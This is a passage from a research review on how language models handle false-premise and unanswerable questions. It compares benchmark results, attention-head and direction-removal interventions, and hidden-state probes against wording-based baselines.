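Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, tested the same behaviour on thousands of questions. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and kept only those that a model gave correctly when asked directly. They then changed one detail of each fact and built questions on the altered version. For example, Einstein received the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics, but they asked why he was awarded the 1920 prize.

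Llama-2-13b, an open-weight chat model from 2023, scored 24.3% on 4,004 false-premise questions about films. It scored 100% on the matching direct questions, but only because Yuan and colleagues had discarded every fact it got wrong. The drop is still striking, since the model could state each of these facts when asked directly. Its score on the false-premise questions also depended heavily on phrasing, ranging from 0.8% to 52.1% across four question templates.

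The scoring rule probably understates the model's performance somewhat, because it counted an answer as correct only if the answer contained the true detail. A reply that Einstein did not win a prize in 1920 would count as a failure unless it also mentioned 1921.

### Measurements from 2026

Later models do better, but they still accept many false premises. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) collected about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge and turned each into five queries. The first query is neutral. The others assume the claim with increasing force, and the last is a demand for an article that supports it with citations. Another language model classified each response as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing with it or staying neutral.

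The table shows how often the responses were accurate, meaning they agreed with a true claim or disagreed with a false one. For GPT-5 Mini, "off" means the minimal reasoning setting. For GPT-5 Mini and GPT-OSS 20B, "on" means the medium setting.

| Model | False claims, reasoning off | False claims, reasoning on | True claims, reasoning off | True claims, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45.1% | 58.1% | 64.2% | 75.1% |
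| Qwen 3 8B | 54.7% | 67.2% | 76.8% | 69.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 59.7% | 66.3% | 80.0% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63.3% | 68.3% | 74.3% | 74.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.6% | 73.2% | 70.4% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 73.7% | 87.2% | 86.2% |

With reasoning on, the models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. Reasoning raised every model's accuracy on false claims by 2 to 13 points. But Qwen 3 8B's accuracy on true claims fell by 7 points, so part of its gain may come from disagreeing more often in general.

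These averages include the neutral queries, which assume nothing, so some of the failures must come from a lack of knowledge. But accuracy fell as the queries assumed the claim more strongly, which shows that the premise had an effect too. On the most forceful queries, the reasoning models failed to challenge 37% to 70% of false claims. Those queries ask for a persuasive article, though, and a model might comply even if it could identify the claim as false.

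The researchers also read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model had expressed uncertainty in its reasoning before supporting the claim. The tests included only models available in December 2025.

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested an Apple language model with about 3 billion parameters that already runs on people's devices and that outside developers can build apps on. They gave it 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about a property of something that doesn't exist. It declined to answer or corrected the premise in 30.9% of cases. In the other 69.1%, it made up an answer and rated its confidence at 80 or more out of 100. It wrongly declined only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions.

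Three open-weight models of similar size did much better than Apple's model on the same false-premise questions. Gemma-3-4B confidently made up answers to 26.4%, Llama-3.2-3B to 12.7% and Ministral-3B to 7.3%. Small models can therefore avoid most of these errors, at least on this set. The exact gaps are less certain, because Apple's model ran on a laptop and had to produce answers in a fixed structure, while the others ran on a remote service. The grader also detected corrections by matching set phrases, so it could have missed unusually worded ones. Pandey and colleagues didn't record which version of Apple's model they tested, and an update may have changed its behaviour.

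### Attention heads that carry the false detail

Yuan and colleagues also tried to explain why a model that can state a fact fails to use it. They proposed that a few attention heads, which they called "false premise heads", carry the false detail forward and so disrupt the model's recall of the true one.

To find them, they needed a measure of whether the model could still recall the fact after reading the misleading question. They appended a fill-in-the-blank sentence to each question, asking the model to complete the original fact. The probability of the true answer, such as 1921, then shows how well recall has survived. They measured the influence of each head in three steps:

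1. They ran the model on the original question and saved the output of every head.
2. They replaced the false detail with a meaningless placeholder, such as "XX" for the year, ran the model again and saved the outputs.
3. They returned to the original question and gave one head its output from the placeholder run, while holding all the other heads at their outputs from the first run.

The influence of head $h$ is the resulting change in the model's score for the true answer $o$:

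$$E_h = P'_h(o) - P(o)$$

Here $P(o)$ comes from the first run and $P'_h(o)$ from the third. In an invented example where the true answer has a probability of 0.20 in the first run and 0.35 in the third, the head's influence is 0.15, which means that hiding the false detail from this one head makes the true answer more likely.

In Llama-2-7b, a few heads, mostly in the first half of the network, had far more influence than the rest. The two that the researchers examined closely attended mainly to nearby words and largely ignored the rest of the question, which might explain why the model accepts the false date without connecting it to Einstein.

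They then tested the explanation with an intervention called FAITH, which sets the output of the selected heads to zero at the words that state the false detail. They applied it to 5 heads in the 7-billion-parameter model and 15 or 20 in the 13-billion-parameter one, roughly 1% of the heads or less. The table compares FAITH with the best of three existing methods for making models more truthful.

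| Model and question set | No intervention | Best existing method | FAITH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b, films | 46.5% | 51.5% | 77.7% |
| Llama-2-7b, prizes | 14.4% | 23.2% | 38.6% |
| Llama-2-13b, films | 24.3% | 37.5% | 59.0% |
| Llama-2-13b, prizes | 4.8% | 23.6% | 24.3% |

Silencing randomly chosen heads had almost no effect, leaving the 7-billion-parameter model at 46.2% on films. So the selected heads matter for these questions.

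It is less clear that these heads form a general mechanism. In the smaller model, heads found using prize questions worked about as well on the film questions as heads found using film questions, with both scoring around 77%. In the larger model, the result depended on the prize template used to find the heads. Heads from one template raised the film score to 63.0%, but heads from another raised it only to 38.2%, and most of that gain came from two of the four film templates.

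FAITH also can't serve as a detector, because someone must first mark the false words in the question. It then weakens the effect of those words, and the model often supplies the true detail instead. This supports the claim that the false detail was interfering with recall. But a model could supply the true detail without registering a contradiction, just as a person who didn't hear the wrong year might give the right one. The evaluation also used only false-premise questions, so it doesn't show whether silencing these heads would make the model worse at reading true details.

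### Detecting false premises in real users' questions

Testing whether hidden states distinguish false premises from sound ones requires questions of both kinds. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) took 500 of each from the official test set of CREPE, the dataset of questions from a Reddit forum. Each question had at most 300 characters. Wagner gave them to five open-weight models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, asked for an answer in a few words, and compared several ways of detecting the false premises.

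Some of the methods use only the model's output. One is answer confidence, measured here as the average log probability of the answer's tokens. Wagner tested this measure on its own and also trained a logistic regression on it together with a measure of uncertainty about the first token. For P(IK), short for "I know", he asked the model whether it could answer the question correctly and recorded the probability of "yes". For P(True), he asked the model to judge the answer it had just given. For the premise check, he asked it whether the question rested on a false or mistaken premise.

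The bag-of-words baseline classifies each question using only the words it contains, without the language model, so its score measures how well wording alone predicts the label. The probe and the difference of means both use the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The table gives AUROC on the half of the questions that Wagner kept for testing.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
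|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence, raw | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Answer confidence, trained | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| P(IK) | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Premise check | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Bag of words | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Probe | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Difference of means | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

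Answer confidence is close to useless for detecting false premises. The models assigned their answers about the same probability whether the premise was true or false, and training a classifier on these probabilities didn't help.

Asking about the premise worked better for four of the models, but their answers leaned heavily towards "no false premise". On average, Qwen2.5-7B gave sound questions a 0.93 probability of being sound and false-premise questions a 0.84 probability. Qwen2.5-3B judged nearly every question sound and did worse than chance.

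Telling a model to correct false premises can make it object to sound questions too. When Wagner gave Llama-3.1-8B this instruction, it objected to 74% of the false-premise questions and 57% of the sound ones in a smaller sample. In one case it denied that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is an antibiotic. Without the instruction it explicitly objected to none, although the prompt asked for only a few words, which left little room for objections. Giving the instruction only when the probe suggests a false premise makes the objections more selective, as a later section explains.

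Both methods that read hidden states beat every output method on every model. The ordinary probe's lead is sometimes small. On Qwen2.5-14B, it scored 0.71 and the premise check scored 0.67. With about 500 test questions, an AUROC near 0.7 has a margin of error of roughly 0.05, so this gap could be chance. The difference of means has a clearer lead, beating the best output method by at least 0.08. All five models were tested on the same questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent experiments would be.

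The difference of means surprisingly outperformed the probe, which had done better on every passage dataset in the previous section. The probe was trained on only about 500 questions, some with doubtful labels, so it may have fitted chance patterns that the simpler method avoids.

All of Wagner's output methods also rely on a single answer. Comparing several answers might detect more. Pandey and colleagues drew five answers to each question from Apple's model and abstained when the answers disagreed, which cut confidently made-up answers from 75.0% to 2.6% on 76 false-premise questions. But the same method answered only 28.2% of ordinary factual questions, so disagreement between answers is far from specific to false premises.

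### Why the scores are lower than for passages

An AUROC of 0.74 to 0.78 corresponds to about 68% to 71% accuracy on a balanced set if both classes have normally distributed scores with the same spread. The difference of means in the previous section reached macro F1 scores of 76 to 96 on passages. Accuracy and macro F1 differ slightly, but CREPE is clearly much harder.

One likely reason is that the models often haven't learned that the premise is false. One CREPE question is what uses up the missing 70 gigabytes on a one-terabyte hard disk. No space is missing, and the two figures differ only because bytes can be counted in multiples of 1,000 or 1,024. Another is why saunas don't cause severe burns if water has to reach 100 degrees to become steam. If a model hasn't learned the relevant science, its hidden states contain no information about the error for a detector to recover. Yuan and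 colleagues avoided this problem by first checking that the model could state each fact. Wagner's experiment has no such check, so its scores combine cases where the model lacks the knowledge with cases where it fails to apply it.

Many of the premises are also implicit. When Yu and colleagues sorted 50 of CREPE's false-premise questions, 22% assumed a false property and another 22% a false relationship between facts, often a causal one. For instance, one person asked why people can't reproduce Roman concrete with today's technology. The questioner assumed that technology is the obstacle, but according to the top-rated comment, the exact recipe was lost. To detect such a premise, a model has to work out what the questioner assumes before it can judge whether the assumption is true.

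The labels are debatable, even though a third annotator settled disagreements between the first two. One question was labeled as having a false premise because it says that light bounces off objects, which most people would accept as an everyday description. Another assumes that insects have short lives, which is true of many insects but not all. A different team found false premises in only 10% of questions from the same forum, rather than a quarter, because it didn't count premises that a comment rejected only in part.

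Wrong labels lower the score of even a perfect detector. Suppose that a share $e$ of the labels in each class is wrong at random. When both labels in a pair are right, the detector ranks the pair correctly. When one is wrong, both questions really belong to the same class, and the detector is right half the time. When both are wrong, it always appears to be mistaken. Its AUROC is therefore

$$(1-e)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2e(1-e) = 1-e$$

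A perfect detector would score 0.90 if 10% of the labels were wrong. For its score to fall to 0.78, 22% of the labels in each class would have to be wrong. That seems high for a dataset whose annotators voted on the labels, so debatable labels probably explain only part of the gap.

CREPE also has fewer shortcuts than datasets whose answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources. Detectors' low scores on it may therefore better reflect how well they would work on real users' questions.

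### Falsehoods that a question takes for granted

Using simple facts avoids some of these difficulties. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, studied Minerva-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model trained mainly on Italian and English. They chose 25 well-known facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and wrote a false version of each. They presented each falsehood in five different prompts, all in Italian. One prompt asked a question that took the falsehood for granted, such as "How many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" The other four put the falsehood forward more openly and then asked for the truth.

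| How the prompt presented the falsehood | Errors on 25 facts |
|---|---|
| Taken for granted in the question | 18 |
| Attributed to general agreement | 4 |
| Attributed to an invented source | 3 |
| Stated as a premise | 3 |
| Suggested by a leading question | 1 |

The model also answered all 20 control questions with true premises correctly. Of the 25 facts, it got 16 wrong only when the question took the falsehood for granted, and one wrong only when the prompt stated the falsehood as a premise. This difference is too large to attribute to chance. However, 25 facts are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, since the 18 errors on questions that took the falsehood for granted are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 52% to 86%.

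The comparison also combines the effect of presupposing a falsehood with the effect of asking about another subject. Davide and Collovà's list of prompts shows that the question varies across the five versions, although they describe it as identical. Most of the questions that took the falsehood for granted asked about something else, such as a population or a date, while the others asked for the disputed fact itself. A model that gives a population has less reason to mention Paris, and an automatic check for the true name would count an answer without it as an error. In ordinary conversation, presupposing something and asking about something else usually go together, because people don't ask about what they take for granted.

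To see whether the true name was present inside the model, the researchers used a Jacobian lens. The lens estimates how a hidden state at one layer affects the words the model eventually outputs, and uses that estimate to rank the whole vocabulary. In 25 of the 29 errors, the true name was among the top ten tokens in at least one layer from 19 to 29, out of 32. The researchers found it in 21 errors with a simpler tool that skips the estimate.

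This is good evidence that the model had retrieved the right name, but weaker evidence that it had registered a conflict. The phrase "capital of France" would probably bring up "Paris" even if the model didn't compare it with "London", and searching several layers gave the name several chances to appear.

Davide and Collovà then tested whether the false name was holding the true one back. The lens gives each token a direction $v$ in the hidden states. Scaling $v$ to length 1 and subtracting the part of each hidden state $h$ that lies along it removes that direction:

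$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

They removed the false name's direction at every position in layers 19 to 29 and had the model answer again. Two people judged the new answers without knowing which intervention had produced them. In the 25 cases where the lens had found the true name, 11 answers were now correct, 5 were partly corrected, 6 were unchanged and 3 were worse. Removing a random direction corrected no answers.

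This fits the idea behind FAITH that a false detail interferes with recall, although it doesn't test the heads that Yuan and colleagues identified. Those heads were mostly in the first half of a different model, while this intervention worked in later layers. The two findings are compatible if the false detail enters in early layers and affects word choice in later ones, but neither experiment traced that path. Both interventions also require knowing in advance which name is false.

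A probe can score a new question without this information. Davide and Collovà trained one on 640 prompts about 64 other facts, pairing each false prompt with a true one that differed only in the name. The probe was right 77% of the time at layer 10 and about 61% in layers 19 to 29, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the paired prompts share almost all their wording, this is some of the more direct evidence that hidden states reflect whether a premise is true. A probe could still succeed partly by detecting which names usually occur together, such as "Paris" and "France".

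At layer 10, the probe flagged 18 of the 29 prompts that the model had got wrong and 4 of the 20 controls with true premises. It therefore picked up a difference in many cases where the model accepted the falsehood, but it raised too many false alarms to be reliable.

Removing the probe's direction from the hidden states restored none of the 25 true answers and changed only three replies. The researchers take this as proof that a model can encode a distinction without using it. Their experiment does not establish this, because they removed the direction only in layers 19 to 29. The probe worked best at layer 10, so the model could already have used the information before layer 19.

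## Is the detector reading answerability or wording?

A probe can score highly without detecting whether questions have answers. Suppose a dataset's unanswerable questions all come from online discussion sites and its answerable ones from quizzes. A probe that detected only the genre would separate the two almost perfectly but fail on an unanswerable question written like a quiz question. SelfAware and KUQ, the two datasets of known-unknowns, are close to this case because their answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources.

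### How much wording gives away on SelfAware and KUQ

SelfAware's answerable questions come from SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, three datasets of factual questions. Yin and colleagues matched them to the unanswerable questions by meaning, but questions on the same subject can still be worded very differently. For example, one unanswerable question begins "Are we alone in the universe", while a question from a factual dataset is more likely to be about who discovered a particular planet.

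A bag-of-words classifier that Wagner trained on SelfAware reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for probes on five models. Kamiński and colleagues used 600 questions, twice as many as Wagner, and a classifier that gives more weight to rarer words. Their classifier scored 0.94 and their probes about 0.995.

Crowdworkers wrote KUQ's unanswerable questions specially, but Amayuelas and colleagues took the answerable ones from the same three datasets as SelfAware and matched them with the same sentence-comparison model. KUQ is therefore not a fully independent check. The word classifier of Kamiński and colleagues scored 0.94 on KUQ too, and when they trained it on either dataset and tested it on the other, it scored 0.89 to 0.91. A probe that works on both datasets may have learned only what their factual questions have in common.

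The probes beat the word classifiers. On SelfAware, the word classifier of Kamiński and colleagues ranked about 6% of pairs wrongly, while their probes got only about 0.5% wrong. However, a bag of words is a crude measure of wording, because it ignores word order and treats synonyms as unrelated. A language model's hidden states reflect both word order and similarity of meaning, so a probe could beat the classifier just by recognising philosophical questions better.

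*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) argues that SelfAware doesn't test a model's awareness of its own knowledge. "Do you like to go to the mountains?" counts as unanswerable however much a model has learned about mountains, so classifying it requires only reading comprehension. This is a good objection to using SelfAware as a test of self-knowledge. It is less damaging to a detector of unanswerable questions, which would be right for a good reason if it recognized that the question asks for a personal preference, though not if it relied on the words "do you like".

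Seo and colleagues propose measuring the score a detector could get from the question alone and subtracting it from the detector's total score. The remainder estimates the contribution of information about the model itself. On SelfAware, a baseline that uses only the question's words scores 0.94, so even a perfect probe would have a remainder of only 0.06. Researchers therefore need datasets where wording poorly predicts answerability.

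### Near-identical questions with opposite labels

Word classifiers do much worse on the datasets of mathematics problems and passages. On SUM, UMWP, SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, the probes of Kamiński and colleagues beat the word baseline by 0.44 to 0.72 AUROC. AUROC cannot exceed 1.0, so the baseline scored at most 0.56 on each of the four datasets.

On the two datasets made of minimal pairs, MuSiQue and SUM, the word classifier scored 0.48 and 0.24. Guessing would score 0.5, so the first is close to chance and the second is far below it. Kamiński and colleagues attribute both scores to the minimal pairs but don't explain why a score would fall below 0.5.

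The likely reason is how cross-validation divides the pairs. The researchers split each dataset into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four. If the split ignores the pairing, a test question's twin is in the training data about 80% of the time. Suppose an answerable problem about marbles is in the training data and its unanswerable twin is in the test data. The classifier has learned to associate "marbles" with answerable problems, so it gives the twin a low score. The reverse happens when the unanswerable version is in the training data.

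In the extreme case, a classifier would simply give each test question its twin's label, or a neutral score if the twin was missing. It would never rank an unanswerable question above an answerable one. The two would tie only when both their twins were missing, which happens about 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). A tie counts as half a success, so the AUROC would be about 0.02. The actual classifier did better on SUM, perhaps because some edits add helpful words such as "some".

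*Teaching Key Machine Learning Principles Using Anti-learning Datasets* (2020) shows a similar effect on artificial data. Some of its data follows the "exclusive or" rule, where changing one input reverses the label, much as one edit does in a minimal pair. One standard classifier never exceeded 50% accuracy on unseen examples, no matter how finely the researchers divided the data.

Reversing the predictions on SUM would raise the score from 0.24 to 0.76, but the reversed classifier would be useless in practice. It would succeed only on problems whose twins it had already seen with the opposite label, and a new problem from a user has no such twin.

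The below-chance baseline also exaggerates the probes' lead. The 72-point lead presumably comes from SUM, which would put the best probe there at about 0.96, or 46 points above chance. This is still a very strong result, especially since the probes were tested on the same splits. Twins have similar hidden states as well as similar words, so a probe that relied on a problem's topic would also have scored below 0.5.

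Minimal pairs can still contain clues that a word classifier misses. In SUM, every unanswerable problem is an edited version of an answerable one, so the label also indicates whether a language model has edited the text. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* lists five kinds of edit. Some remove a key condition or make it vague, but others add conditions that conflict with real-world logic, ask about an object the problem never mentions, or delete the question. A probe might detect that a problem reads oddly, or that it asks nothing, without detecting that a quantity is missing. The replaced paragraphs in MuSiQue could also fit poorly with the rest of the passage. Chen and colleagues' classifier did well on their version of MuSiQue without seeing the questions, which suggests that such clues can exist.

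### Removing what the words predict

SelfAware has no minimal pairs, so Kamiński and colleagues tried to remove the influence of wording from the hidden states themselves. This method, lexical residualization, has four steps:

1. Represent each question by a list of numbers $x$ that records which words it contains, with rarer words weighted more heavily.
2. Using only the training questions, fit a regression that predicts the hidden state $h$ from $x$.
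3. For every question, subtract the prediction from the actual hidden state.
4. Train a probe on what remains and test it on the held-out questions.

If the regression is linear, with weights $B$ and constants $c$, the remainder is

$$r = h - (Bx + c)$$

For example, suppose each hidden state has two numbers and $x$ records only whether the question contains the word "future". The average training state is (5, 1) for questions with the word and (2, 1) for questions without it. Subtracting the matching average leaves a remainder of (1, 2) both for a question with the word and state (6, 3) and for a question without the word and state (3, 3). The original states differ in their first number, but a probe trained on the remainders can't use the difference that goes with "future".

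Neuroscientists use the same procedure on brain recordings. For example, *Family lexicon*, a study of how the brain encodes familiar people and places, used it to remove the effect of name length. It is important to fit the regression on the training data alone, as that study did, so that information about the test examples doesn't leak into the result.

After residualization, probes on SelfAware scored 0.81 to 0.92 across the six models, down from about 0.995. Wording that a simple classifier can use therefore explains some, but not all, of the original performance. The hidden states also separated answerable from unanswerable questions among those the word classifier had misclassified, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. A detector that relied on the same words would have done badly on these questions.

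The scores after residualization could overestimate or underestimate how well the hidden states represent answerability. They could be too high because the regression removes only what it can predict from individual words, so the effects of phrasing, sentence structure and general style may remain. Some of the influence of individual words probably remains too, because a few hundred questions are not many for learning how thousands of words affect a hidden state. The scores could be too low because the procedure also removes information about answerability wherever it coincides with wording. If questions with "future" are usually unanswerable because nobody knows the future, subtracting the word's effect also subtracts some of the information the detector should use.

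Kamiński and colleagues accept that residualization reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Residualization also changes how well probes trained on SelfAware work on mathematics problems, as discussed in a later section.

### Changing only the name in the question

Researchers can also keep the form of a question fixed and change only the person or place it asks about. Wagner did this with ordinary factual questions about countries, some well known and others invented. A question about an invented country has no answer, but it looks nothing like the philosophical questions in SelfAware.

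A probe trained on SelfAware separated questions about real countries from questions about invented ones with an AUROC of 0.76, and a probe trained on the country questions scored 0.64 on SelfAware. Shared vocabulary can't easily explain these results, because the unanswerable questions in the two sets have almost no words in common. But Wagner ran this test on only one model, Gemma 2 2B, and both scores are far below the 0.98 that the SelfAware probe reached on SelfAware itself. A probe could also pick out the invented countries just because their names are unfamiliar to any model.

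The hidden states had no advantage over the output here. The model's confidence in its answers separated real from invented countries with an AUROC of 0.90, better than the SelfAware probe, because the model was less confident about unfamiliar names.

Wagner's other test avoids invented names. He built sets of matched groups, which he calls gates, about capitals, official languages and currencies. A group on capitals includes one item that pairs a country with its correct capital and another that pairs it with a wrong one. A third item concerns a real country the model probably knows too little about, such as Nauru or Comoros. The detector has to pick out these "unknown" items.

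For Gemma 2 2B, the detector combined 16 sparse autoencoder features, which Wagner selected using separate groups. For Qwen2.5-3B, it was an ordinary probe. The table compares both detectors' AUROC with that of an uncertainty measure based only on the model's output.

| Relation | Model | Groups | Hidden states | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Gemma 2 2B | 59 | 0.978 | 0.552 |
| Languages | Gemma 2 2B | 28 | 0.931 | 0.418 |
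| Currencies | Gemma 2 2B | 28 | 1.000 | 0.549 |
| Capitals | Qwen2.5-3B | 59 | 0.802 | 0.522 |
| Languages | Qwen2.5-3B | 28 | 0.870 | 0.452 |

The hidden states did better by at least 0.28 AUROC in every case. With 28 groups, an AUROC has a margin of error of roughly 0.1 to 0.15, so the gaps are too large to be chance, but the exact scores are not reliable. For example, the score of 1.000 for currencies doesn't mean the detector would be perfect on a larger set.

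A detector could succeed on these sets by picking up on how famous a country is. To test this, Wagner selected 30 groups of capitals whose countries had similar populations and on which a prominence measure, fixed in advance, did no better than chance. The detector's AUROC was still 0.96. This makes fame a less likely explanation, though population and a simple prominence measure may not capture how often a country appears in a model's training text.

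The bigger limitation is that the "unknown" questions have answers. The capital of Comoros is Moroni, and a larger model would probably answer correctly. Wagner chose these countries from lists made before he tested any model, and counted any attempt to answer as a mistake, even if the answer was right. The experiment therefore shows that hidden states can distinguish familiar from unfamiliar subjects when the wording is the same, but it does not directly show that they can distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions.

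### What a sound test needs

A probe should at least be compared with a classifier that uses only the words of the question, with the same training and test questions for both. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) applies a stricter test, comparing each probe with the strongest of four baselines that use only the prompt. One baseline uses the words. The other three use numerical features of the text, and two of them add the subject area or the expected difficulty. The stricter test matters because shortcuts can come from a question's content as well as its style. In Kazei's dataset, nearly every question about events after the model's training mentions a year, so a classifier can identify those questions from the date.

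Kazei's probes predicted whether a model would refuse to answer or give a wrong answer, which is not the same as detecting unanswerability. They beat the best baseline by 16.3 percentage points of accuracy for Gemma 2 2B and 7.4 for Qwen3-1.7B. For Llama 3.2 3B, the lead was 2.2 points, which is within the normal variation between test splits.

Another good baseline is a classifier trained on sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as well as its words. *Structured but Silent* (2026) uses one in a study of whether hidden states show which capabilities a request requires. The researchers also wrote 220 requests to have misleading wording. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored 94.0% on the regular test set but 60.5% on these requests, where the text baselines, including the embedding classifier, scored 36% to 39%. So the hidden states contained more than the baselines could recover,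 but the probe had also benefited from wording that usually pointed to the right answer. Wagner and Kamiński and colleagues compared their SelfAware probes only with word classifiers, so it is unknown how well sentence embeddings would do there.

A shuffled-label control can't replace a word baseline, because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and the wording as well as the link between the labels and answerability. With shuffled labels, the probes of Kamiński and colleagues scored 0.47 to 0.52 on all six datasets, as they should, but a probe that detected only the genre of a question would also pass this check.

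Minimal pairs address the wording problem more directly, if researchers keep both members of a pair on the same side of the train/test split. Otherwise a detector that relies on topic can fall below chance, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. Researchers should also edit the answerable questions, changing details that don't affect whether they have an answer, so that a detector gains nothing by recognizing edited text.

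The choice of layer should not depend on the test labels. Kazei points out that comparing the best of 29 layers with the best of only four baselines tends to give the probe a small lead even when the hidden states add nothing, so he is suspicious of leads of a couple of points. This effect could not explain leads of 44 points or more on mathematics and passages, but it could matter for the much smaller leads on SelfAware and KUQ. Wagner avoided the problem on SelfAware by choosing the layer with part of the training data.

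The main gap is the lack of a dataset that pairs known-unknowns with answerable questions in matching wording, which Kamiński and colleagues also call for. Some pairs would be easy to write. The KUQ paper gives "How many planets are there in the universe?" as an example of a known-unknown, and replacing "the universe" with "the solar system" makes it answerable. Questions about the future are harder to match, because a word like "will" is part of what makes them unanswerable.

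## Is answerability a different signal from confidence in the answer?

A language model can give a wrong answer to a question that has a right one, such as what the capital of Comoros is. It can also answer a question that no one can answer yet, such as which stock will perform best over the next ten years. These failures are easy to confuse because the model may have little confidence in either answer. The usual abstention method withholds any answer whose confidence falls below a threshold, without trying to separate the two failures. But they need different remedies, since a larger model or a search engine could find the capital but not the stock.

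The results on CREPE suggest that hidden-state detectors do more than measure low confidence indirectly, because answer confidence was close to useless there and the detectors were not. If they measured only low confidence, they would add little to this recipe. CREPE's questions call for long explanations, which Wagner had no simple way of marking right or wrong, so he used SelfAware to compare answerability with correctness on the same questions.

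### Reading correctness and answerability from the same questions

Wagner gave five models 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions from SelfAware (120 of each for Qwen2.5-3B) and asked for answers of a few words. He checked the answers to the answerable questions against the dataset's accepted answers. This gave three groups: questions the model answered correctly, questions it answered wrongly, and unanswerable questions. The models got 28% to 42% of the answerable questions right.

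He then trained four logistic regressions for each model. Two used only measures of the model's output, namely the answer's average log probability and the entropy of the first token, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible first tokens. The other two used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. In each pair, one regression predicted whether a question was answerable, and the other predicted whether the model's answer to an answerable question was correct. The table gives their AUROC on the half of the questions kept for testing.

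| Prediction | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerability, from output | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Answerability, from hidden state | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Correctness, from output | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Correctness, from hidden state | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

The gap on answerability is far too large to be due to chance. The 95% intervals for the hidden-state scores all start at 0.93 or higher, while those for the output scores all end at 0.76 or lower.

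The correctness scores are much less certain because each test half contains only about 18 to 32 correct answers. The interval for Qwen2.5-3B's hidden states runs from 0.42 to 0.75, which includes chance. For Gemma, Wagner used separate data to choose a layer, which scored 0.64 on the test questions, while another of the three candidates scored 0.74. Checking answers against a fixed list can also mark a correct but unusually worded answer as wrong.

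Even so, the hidden states of the larger models clearly contain information about both correctness and answerability. Wagner therefore claims only a crossed pattern, in which answer confidence mostly reflects whether an attempt succeeded and reveals little about whether the model should have made the attempt. He doesn't claim that the two signals are fully independent.

He describes the regressions as having equal capacity, which is only partly true. They are the same kind of classifier, but the output versions have two inputs and the hidden-state versions have thousands. The low scores on answerability show only that these two measures of confidence contain little of the relevant information, and the output as a whole could still contain more.

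To fit the larger models on a laptop, Wagner compressed the parameters of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models to 8 bits each and those of the 14-billion-parameter model to 4 bits. Qwen2.5-3B had almost the same answerability score with compression (0.972) as without it (0.973). That is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence about the 14-billion-parameter model, which was compressed more heavily. Output confidence predicted correctness unusually badly on that model, and the cause could be the compression, the small sample or something about the model itself.

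### What a pure correctness signal would score

Output confidence scored between 0.54 and 0.67 at predicting whether a question was answerable, mostly a little above chance. Even this small margin may come entirely from information about whether the answer was correct.

Suppose a score perfectly separates the model's correct answers from everything else, and gives wrong answers and answers to unanswerable questions the same low value. The model answers a share $a$ of the answerable questions correctly. Now compare a random answerable question with a random unanswerable one. The answerable question scores higher if the model got it right, and the two tie if it didn't. The score's AUROC for answerability is therefore

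$$a + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a) = \frac{1+a}{2}$$

For accuracies of 0.28 to 0.42, this gives 0.64 to 0.71. The output regressions scored below this value on every model, so the information confidence carries about correctness could alone explain their results.

The formula also shows that the low scores depend partly on how often these models were wrong. For a model that answered 90% of the answerable questions correctly, the same perfect correctness signal would score 0.95 on answerability. Confidence might therefore look like a much better detector of unanswerable questions in a stronger model, even if it still couldn't distinguish unanswerable questions from those the model got wrong. Comparing the three groups directly is therefore more informative.

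### Wrong answers sit at the corner of an L

Wagner standardized both scores, so 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. These are the means for Gemma 2 2B. A high answerability score means the hidden state resembles those of answerable questions.

| Group | Answer confidence | Answerability score |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answered wrongly | −0.23 | 0.86 |
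| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

On a graph with confidence on the horizontal axis and answerability on the vertical, the three means form an upside-down L. The wrong answers are at the corner, the correct answers are a full unit to the right at almost the same height, and the unanswerable questions are 1.76 units below the corner.

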